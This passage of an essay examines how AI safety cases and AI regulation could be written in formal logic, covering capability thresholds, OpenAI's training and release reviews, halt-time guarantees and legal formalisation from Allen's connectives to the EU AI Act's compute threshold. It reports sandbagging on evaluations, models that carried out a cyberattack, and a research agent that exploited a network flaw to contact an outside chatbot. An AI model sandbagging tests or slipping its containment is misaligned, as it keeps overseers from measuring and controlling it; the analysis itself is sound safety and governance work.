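The threshold has a similar problem. The evaluation should show that the system can't bring a non-expert up to the performance of someone in a higher tier, such as a "cybersecurity apprentice" with one to three years' experience. But the paper's example of a specific claim is that the system "did not score higher than" the apprentice baseline. A system that scores exactly as well as an apprentice satisfies this claim but violates the broader one. Few systems will score exactly at the baseline, so this matters less than the gap between conventional and novel attacks, but it is just as easy to fix.

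#### From "did not" to "cannot"

The last step is the hardest, because a test shows only what a system did. To conclude that it can't do better, evaluators must show that they drew out its full ability, for example with better prompts, extra software tools and further training. The template requires them to make at least as much effort as a real attacker's "reasonably foreseeable" capabilities would allow. Two competent evaluators could easily disagree about what is reasonably foreseeable for a foreign intelligence service.

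"Capability" also has two meanings. *Safety cases for frontier AI* considers whether a system could cause serious harm if it tried, while Goemans and colleagues mostly ask what a person could do with the system's help. A model that can't carry out an attack might still explain one clearly. The template from Goemans and colleagues allows for this by including both automated tests and experiments in which people work with the system.

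A formula such as Capable(system, task) would hide most of these complications. Capable(system, task, method, date) is better because it shows that the result depends on how and when evaluators tested the system. A developer who wants to claim outright that the system can't do the task then has to write "for every method", which no set of tests can establish because it includes methods that nobody has invented. The template partly addresses this by setting cautious thresholds, so that a somewhat better method won't make the system dangerous.

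A system might also deliberately do badly on a test, which researchers call *sandbagging*. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues thought the models of that time were very unlikely to be capable of it. They assume, without giving evidence, that poor testing and sandbagging are the only important reasons for a misleadingly low score.

Since the July 2026 break-in, developers can't argue that some models are incapable of a serious cyberattack, because those models have carried one out. The safety case then has to rest on safeguards or on the model's own good behaviour, so it depends on words such as "contained" and "aligned" where it previously depended on "capability".

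### What OpenAI asks for

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* forbids the company to deploy a model with a "High" level of dangerous capability until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. A model at the higher "Critical" level also needs safeguards during development. Under the framework, an internal advisory group makes a recommendation, the company's leaders accept or reject it, and a board committee oversees them. "Sufficiently" is still vague, but this process settles whose interpretation counts.

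The *Frontier Governance Framework* contains a phrase that would be easy to formalise wrongly. OpenAI uses "systemic" risks to mean "both catastrophic risks" under a California law and systemic risks under the EU AI Act. A translator who follows the word "and" might join these two conditions with ∧, which would leave out every risk that only one of the laws covers. The natural meaning is that a risk is systemic if it meets either condition, so the formula should use ∨.

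On 28 September 2026 OpenAI extended its requirements to training. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning run for a frontier model. Ideally these would be full safety cases, but OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. It describes safety cases as arguments "about risk", whereas the older, stricter definition requires an argument that the system is safe.

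The business reporter 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes what the documents have to cover:

- How training reduces the chance that the model learns to misbehave.
- How the company contains the model while it trains.
- How monitoring catches misbehaviour, with a time limit for responding to priority alerts. If nobody responds in time, training pauses automatically.

Someone from another team then looks for flaws in the argument, estimates the risk independently, and writes up the findings in a dissent report. The training team has to reply before the case goes to senior leaders, including the chief scientist, any of whom can veto the run.

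A dissent report is a good way to collect defeaters. It could also catch ambiguities if the dissenter writes down what each main claim means before talking to the training team. People who have discussed a claim tend to interpret it the same way, but someone who reads the case a year later may interpret it differently.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes a safety review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before its release to the public. Each review has to assess both the model and its safeguards. As 日本時事新聞 reports, the company will stop training or withhold a release if the evidence falls short of its standard. What the evidence has to support changes from stage to stage:

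| Stage | What the company mainly relies on |
|---|---|
| Research | Containment and monitoring |
| Use by staff | The model's alignment, filters that block dangerous requests or actions, and monitoring |
| Public release | Alignment, filters, and investigation of misuse afterwards |

"Safe" therefore rests on different claims at each stage. A model can count as safe to train because it is well contained, but that gives little reason to think it is safe for staff to use outside containment, where it has access to the internet and the company's source code.

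The document also includes a precise claim that readers could easily misunderstand. OpenAI has built a system that stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to halt. In temporal logic with time limits, F≤35 means "within 35 seconds", and a reader might take the promise in any of three ways:

- G(instruction → F≤35 stopped)
- G(detection → F≤35 stopped)
- G(breach → F≤35 stopped)

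OpenAI promises only the first formula. On 20 September 2026, a research agent exploited a flaw in its network settings to send questions to an outside chatbot. According to 日本時事新聞, monitoring detected this within 15 minutes, a person began to investigate three minutes later, and the company stopped the job two and a half hours later. If every halt instruction had taken effect within 35 seconds that day, the first formula would have been true, but the third would still have been false.

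Symbols would help a good deal here, because the writer would have to state when the time limit begins. They wouldn't settle what "stopped" means. The promise covers the model's output, but a program the model has already started might keep running, and the company can't recall a message the agent has already sent.

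## Formal notation for AI regulation

A company that has to obey a law must predict how regulators and courts will interpret it, because the company can't reword the law as it could a misunderstood claim in its own safety case. Since the 1950s, lawyers and computer scientists have tried to make such predictions easier by writing statutes in logic or something close to it.

### Allen's six connectives

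Layman Allen, a research fellow at Yale Law School, thought much litigation came from ambiguities that drafters never noticed. In *Symbolic Logic*, Allen (1957) proposed that drafters keep ordinary English for a rule's content and use symbols for the words that join its parts. The system has six connectives: "and", "not", "if… then", "if and only if", and two kinds of "or". "OR" means one or the other but not both, while "&OR" also allows both. Numbering and indentation replace brackets in showing how the parts are grouped.

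One of Allen's examples is structurally ambiguous. The Uniform Sales Act, an American statute, gave an unpaid seller a lien on the goods (a claim on them as security for the debt) "or right to retain them for the price while he is in possession". If "while he is in possession" applies to both rights, a seller who has handed over the goods has no lien. If it applies only to the right to retain them, he still has the lien. In Allen's layout, the drafter has to place the phrase either under both rights or under one.

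The word "if" creates a less obvious ambiguity. Under another section of the same act, a seller could cancel a sale if the goods were undelivered, the buyer had broken the contract in one of several ways, and the seller gave notice. A court could treat notice as one way to cancel or as the only way. The other two conditions are ambiguous in the same way, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 readings. Allen notes that courts resolve such ambiguities inconsistently.

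The method also revealed an omission in a test for insanity proposed by the criminal law scholar Jerome Hall. A jury would decide whether the defendant could understand the physical nature of the act, and whether the defendant could realise that it was wrong. Hall didn't state what followed from the answers, so a jury that answered no to only one question wouldn't know whether to acquit.

Allen was too confident that a famous English will would have been valid if its drafter had been required to choose a symbol for "or". The will left money to "charitable or benevolent" causes of the executors' choosing, but English law let executors choose only among charitable ones. In 1944 the House of Lords held that "or" allowed them to pick a cause that was benevolent without being charitable, so the gift failed. A drafter who didn't know the legal rule might well have chosen "&OR", which expresses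 exactly the meaning that made the gift fail.

Allen kept a lower-case "or" for drafters who wanted to be ambiguous, and left words like "reasonable" unchanged. Allen thought courts could not and should not stop filling the gaps that general wording leaves, but wanted to spare them the gaps that careless drafting creates.

### The British Nationality Act as a program

People still had to apply Allen's rules themselves. In 1983 a group at Imperial College London had a computer apply the rules of a statute. *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program* (Sergot, Sadri et al., 1986) describes how the group translated about 50 of the 1981 act's 73 pages into Prolog, a programming language built on "if" rules. Fariba Sadri, then a student, did the translation in two months without legal help.

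The act's first clause makes a person born in the United Kingdom a citizen if a parent is a citizen or settled there. In simplified form, the rule is:

*x* becomes a citizen on date *y* if
- *x* was born in the UK on date *y*,
- *y* is on or after 1 January 1983, when the act took effect, and
- a parent of *x* was a citizen or settled in the UK on date *y*.

The program asks the user for any facts it needs and can list the rules behind its answer.

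Writing the rules exposed several gaps. The clause doesn't state when a person becomes a citizen, so the group assumed this happens at birth. For abandoned babies they used the day the child was found, because the date of birth may be unknown. They admitted that this only approximates the act. Under the act, such a baby counts as meeting the ordinary conditions, and so presumably also becomes a citizen at birth.

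Abandoned babies also caused a problem with the word "not". Under the act, a newborn found abandoned in the UK counts as having a qualifying parent "unless the contrary is shown". Prolog normally treats a statement as false if it can't prove it. Applied to a baby whose parents are unknown, that convention goes wrong:

1. The program can't prove that a parent qualifies.
2. It therefore concludes that no parent qualifies.
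3. It treats this as showing the contrary, and denies the baby citizenship.

The act is meant to have the opposite result. The group had to distinguish "nobody has shown that a parent qualifies" from "somebody has shown that no parent qualifies", and in practice they left the user to supply some of the negative facts. They also noticed that the act has no provision for cases where someone later identifies the parents and neither qualifies.

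The program left vague terms for people to judge. It could answer that Peter is a citizen "if he is of good character", but it could not determine whether he is of good character. Where the act let a minister extend a time limit at discretion, the program included a rule that applied only if the minister had decided to extend it.

Sergot and colleagues found fewer ambiguities and imprecise passages than they expected, and could usually tell what the drafters meant. They had picked a favourable case, since the act was fairly self-contained and no court rulings had yet complicated it.

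### Catala and tax law

Most statutes state a general rule and then add exceptions, sometimes many pages later. *Catala* (Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko, 2021) presents a programming language with the same structure. Its main example is a section of the US tax code on selling a home. A seller pays no tax on up to $250,000 of profit if they owned the home and used it as their principal residence for at least two of the previous five years. The cap is $500,000 for some married couples.

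In ordinary logic, "the cap is $250,000" and "the cap is $500,000" contradict each other when both apply. Catala's programmers instead mark the couples' cap as an exception, and the program follows three rules:

1. If exactly one exception applies, use it.
2. If no exception applies, use the general rule, provided its own conditions hold.
3. If two or more exceptions apply and none overrides the others, stop and report an error.

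An error means that either the programmer or the legislature has made a mistake. The programmer can't resolve it by silently letting the later line override the earlier one.

The translation raised questions that a reader of the statute could easily miss. One is how many days count as two years. Catala has no unit for a year, so the programmer has to give a number of days, and a tax regulation sets it at 730. Because 2024 was a leap year, someone who owned a house from 1 March 2023 to 27 February 2025 meets the ownership requirement despite being one day short of two calendar years. Another is whether the periods of ownership and use must overlap. They don't have to, so a tenant who lived in a house for two years, then bought it, moved out and sold it two years later can qualify.

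Merigoux and colleagues also encoded the whole French family benefits calculation, which draws on 27 articles of law. Comparing their program with the code behind the government's online calculator showed that the calculator left out an exception for families with one child in overseas territories. The calculator's developers fixed the mistake.

Catala is for laws that mostly describe a calculation, but even for these it takes some judgements as input. For example, a seller who divides the year between two houses has to decide which one is the principal residence before the program can run.

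Lawyers also have to check the code. In a small test, 18 law students with no programming experience read the home-sale program, in which the researchers had reversed one comparison sign. After 15 minutes of questions and answers, seven students said they could certify that the code did exactly what the law required. Only two of the seven had spotted the error. Merigoux and colleagues call this result very encouraging after a two-hour introduction, but five students vouched for a faulty program.

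### Several encodings of one law

The nationality and tax programs each came from a single team, so they don't show whether another team would have written the same rules. *Encoding legislation* (Witt, Huggins and colleagues, 2024) tested this by having legally trained participants independently encode parts of Australia's Copyright Act. *From Legal Texts to Defeasible Deontic Logic via LLMs* (Horner, Mateis and colleagues, 2025) gives figures for what appears to be the same experiment. Three experienced coders first wrote the rules alone, then agreed on a common list of terms and wrote them again separately.

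| Agreement between coders | Working alone | After agreeing on terms |
|---|---|---|
| Terms, exact match | 0–10% | 30–56% |
| Terms, same meaning | About 50% | 85% |
| Rules, exact match | 0% | 10–30% |
| Rules, same meaning | About 3% | 26–53% |

Much of the disagreement evidently came from the choice of primitives, since agreeing on those raised the share of equivalent rules at least eightfold. Even then, the coders wrote equivalent rules at most about half the time. Horner and colleagues attribute such differences to the coders' understanding of the law's purpose and context, and to their style. Differences of style may be harmless, because one coder can write a single rule where another writes three that together have the same effect. To find out how much the differences matter, one would have to compare the encodings' results on the same cases.

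Coppola (2026) did this for Italy's electoral law in *One Vote, Several Parliaments*, using three readings of one step that Crafa had identified in an earlier analysis. Each party has a national total of seats, which officials distribute among 27 constituencies. Within a constituency, leftover seats go to the parties with the largest remainders, except those that have already reached their national total. The law doesn't specify whether officials should finish one constituency before starting the next, or in what order to take them.

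The order in which officials assign leftover seats can change who is elected, even when each party's total stays the same. Suppose North and South each have one leftover seat, parties X and Y are each owed one, and X has the larger remainder in both places. If officials start with North, X wins that seat and reaches its total, so Y gets South. If they start with South, X gets South and Y gets North.

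Coppola applied the readings to the real votes from 2022. One reading handles constituencies in sequence. Reversing the order replaced six deputies with six others, and 1,000 random orders produced 560 different outcomes. The reading that officials use doesn't depend on the order, but it elects four people who would be replaced under the sequential reading in the officials' usual order. The third reading left two seats that no rule in the text could fill.

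The problem with the Italian provision is closer to underspecification than to structural ambiguity. No word in it is obscure, and lawyers don't dispute any single sentence. Coppola's program matched the official result for 389 of the 391 seats it covered, and the other two were already under investigation. To match the officials, the program had to follow their practice as well as the text. For one calculation, the law refers to the votes "of all the lists", but officials count only the lists that qualified for seats.

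If a government publishes both a statute and a program, people also need to know which one prevails. *The Legislative Recipe* (2021) quotes a New Zealand report's view that code should "remain subordinate to legislation". According to that report, enacting code would cause constitutional confusion, and code leaves courts less room to interpret the law. Researchers have also become more doubtful about translating law literally. *From Rules as Code to Mindset Strategies and Aligned Interpretive Approaches* (Burdon, Huggins and colleagues, 2024) describes a shift towards methods that treat coding as interpretation.

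### Language models as coders

Horner and colleagues say an experienced person can encode only four or five pages of law a day, so they tested whether language models could do the encoding. They had the models translate part of an Australian code on how telecoms companies must handle complaints into *defeasible deontic logic*, which has symbols for obligations, permissions and prohibitions and lets some rules override others. For example, the rule that a company may close a complaint if the customer consents overrides the rule that it must not close one.

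The models labelled every obligation, permission and prohibition correctly but had more trouble writing whole rules. A version of GPT-4o with extra training wrote 45 rules, of which 36 fully matched one of the 52 that experts had written. Mistakes included joining conditions with "and" where the law required "or". Current models are much more capable and would probably do better.

The experts' version was also an imperfect standard. One clause requires a company to explain its priorities to customers who are unhappy with its timeframes or who want their complaint treated as urgent. The experts had encoded only the first group, so some models lost marks for including both.

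Sileno and Marino, in *Testing Modelling Fitness of Normative Specification Languages for LLMs*, tested 48 short scenarios with a round-trip translation like Hall and Eiers's. One notation was ODRL, a web standard for permissions and duties. With GPT-5 mini, the two ODRL versions always had the same structure, but the entries in matching positions were identical only 49% of the time. The test was strict, since "car" and "vehicle" would count as different.

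Giving the model ODRL's formal structure, without worked examples, made the two formal versions match much better than giving it neither. But it made the English less similar to the original scenario. A developer who checked only whether the formal versions agreed would have thought the translation had improved. The results are preliminary, and the scenarios were much simpler than a statute.

### A definition and a number in the EU AI Act

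The European Union's AI Act, adopted in June 2024, is a good test of what formal notation could add because it contains both very open-ended terms and at least one exact number.

The Act defines an "AI system" as a machine-based system that operates with "varying levels of autonomy", "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment", and infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content or decisions. Formalising the definition shows that the adaptiveness condition excludes nothing, because "may" turns it into Adaptive(x) ∨ ¬Adaptive(x), which is true of everything. Under the European Commission's guidelines of February 2025, too, a system doesn't have to be adaptive to count as an AI system.

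That leaves "infers" to separate AI from other software. The guidelines exclude some simple programs, such as a traditional chess program that follows fixed rules of thumb, but they aren't binding and don't offer a complete list. The British Nationality Act program is hard to classify. The AI Act's introductory recitals exclude systems that automatically carry out operations using rules written solely by people, and people wrote every rule in that program. But the recitals also include systems that infer from "encoded knowledge", and the program draws conclusions from encoded knowledge. The guidelines count early expert systems for medical diagnosis as AI, which suggests that the nationality program would count too. Using Infers(x) in a formula would not settle whether it does.

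For the most capable models, the Act has a numerical test. It presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and so poses systemic risk, if training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic. A first translation is:

∀m ((GeneralPurpose(m) ∧ TrainingOps(m) > 10²⁵) → PresumedHighImpact(m))

| Part of the formula | What people still have to interpret |
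|---|---|
| m | Whether a modified model is a new model or the same one |
| GeneralPurpose | How much generality is "significant", and which tasks are distinct |
| TrainingOps | Which computation counts as training |
| > 10²⁵ | Nothing |
| PresumedHighImpact | What evidence is enough to overcome the presumption |

The threshold is an exact number, but it is less clear which computation counts toward it. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10²⁴ operations on the main training run, 1 × 10²⁴ to generate artificial training data and 0.5 × 10²⁴ on later refinement. Under the recitals all three count, and the total of 9.5 × 10²⁴ is just under the threshold. If the developer also spent 1 × 10²⁴ on abandoned runs from which its engineers learned how to do the final one, including them would put the model over the threshold. The formula doesn't settle whether to include those runs, but the Commission can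 do so in guidance.

"Presumed" sets a default that can be rebutted, much like the rule for abandoned babies. A provider can argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk despite meeting the threshold, and the Commission decides whether to accept the argument. In Catala, a programmer would write the threshold as the general rule and a successful argument as an exception. The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold.

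### How a clear threshold can miss the risk

The threshold is useful because developers can estimate computation before they train a model, but can't measure the model's abilities until afterwards. However, computation is only a proxy for how dangerous a model is. Suppose training a model able to plan a serious cyberattack takes 4 × 10²⁵ operations, and better methods halve that number every year.

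| Year | Operations needed | Does the presumption apply? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 × 10²⁵ | Yes |
| 1 | 2 × 10²⁵ | Yes |
| 2 | 1 × 10²⁵ | No, because the total must be greater than 10²⁵ |
| 3 | 5 × 10²⁴ | No |

The model is equally dangerous in every row. The threshold can also cover too much, such as an old model that used a lot of computation inefficiently and is now harmless by comparison. Two models with the same total can differ greatly in how dangerous they are if one developer removed material on making pathogens from the training data. A model may also accomplish more when its user lets it reason for longer, which does not add to the training total.

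None of these problems makes the threshold ambiguous. The Act lets the Commission change the threshold as technology improves. That would help as training becomes more efficient, but it would not address the differences between models trained with the same amount of computation.

A term can have an exact meaning that is wrong for its purpose. The Act requires providers of high-risk systems to state their level of "accuracy", which in statistics usually means the share of correct answers. *Symbolic Computation, Standardisation, and the EU AI Act* (Davenport, 2025) gives the example of a cancer that affects 1% of people. A test that always reports "no cancer" is useless but wrong only 1% of the time. In the statistical sense, this makes it more accurate than a test that catches every case but raises a false alarm for 2% of healthy people, which is wrong 1.98% of the time.

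The Commission therefore defined accuracy, in its request to the technical standards bodies, as a system's ability to perform the task it was designed for. This is a better aim but a vaguer one. Davenport explains that the standards now have to specify both the tasks and how to measure performance on them.

### When to leave a term open

Legislators often leave terms vague on purpose. *Logic and Laws* points out that words such as "reasonable" and "excessive" let a court soften a rule that would otherwise be too harsh. Vague terms also let a law cover things its drafters didn't foresee. The Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. A broad definition of "AI system" could cover chatbots when they arrived, but the proposal had no rules for general-purpose models, so legislators had to add them.

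Open terms also make compromise easier. The Act requires an "appropriate type and degree of transparency" for high-risk systems. A legislator who wants detailed disclosure and one who wants very little can both vote for that, each hoping regulators will agree with them. With Allen's notation, they would have to settle some disagreements first, which might make the law clearer or stop it from passing. The notation wouldn't help with "appropriate", because the disagreement there is about what the word means.

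Finally, open terms are harder to evade. Davenport mentions the diesel scandal, in which carmakers programmed cars to recognise an official emissions test. The cars passed the test as written but defeated its purpose. A rule that also forbids "misleading" behaviour during testing gives a regulator grounds to act against a trick nobody predicted.

One objection to open terms is that they may not give companies fair notice. Under the AI Act as adopted, the provider of a general-purpose model can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Such a fine is hard to justify if the company couldn't have known what the law required. Another objection is that open terms may lead to unequal treatment. Authorities in different member states may disagree about what "infers" means, so two companies selling nearly identical software could face different duties.

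Open terms can also give officials too much power. In *Papachristou v. City of Jacksonville* (1972), the US Supreme Court struck down a vagrancy law that covered, among others, people who wandered about without a lawful purpose. People couldn't tell from the law what to avoid, and the police could use it to arrest almost anyone they disliked. An AI regulator with broad power to act against "unacceptable" systems could go easy on favoured companies and pursue their rivals.

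These objections are strongest when a term determines whether a law applies to someone, and when a mistake leads directly to a penalty. A company should be able to tell whether it has to notify a regulator, so an exact threshold is a good choice there, even if it tracks the risk imperfectly. The steps the company must then take to reduce the risk depend much more on the particular model, so a broad standard is easier to defend for those, especially if the regulator warns companies before fining them. As with model specifications, a published record of borderline decisions would make the standard more predictable. Under the AI Act, companies would learn more from a decision on whether a program like the one for the British Nationality Act "infers" than from another definition of the word.
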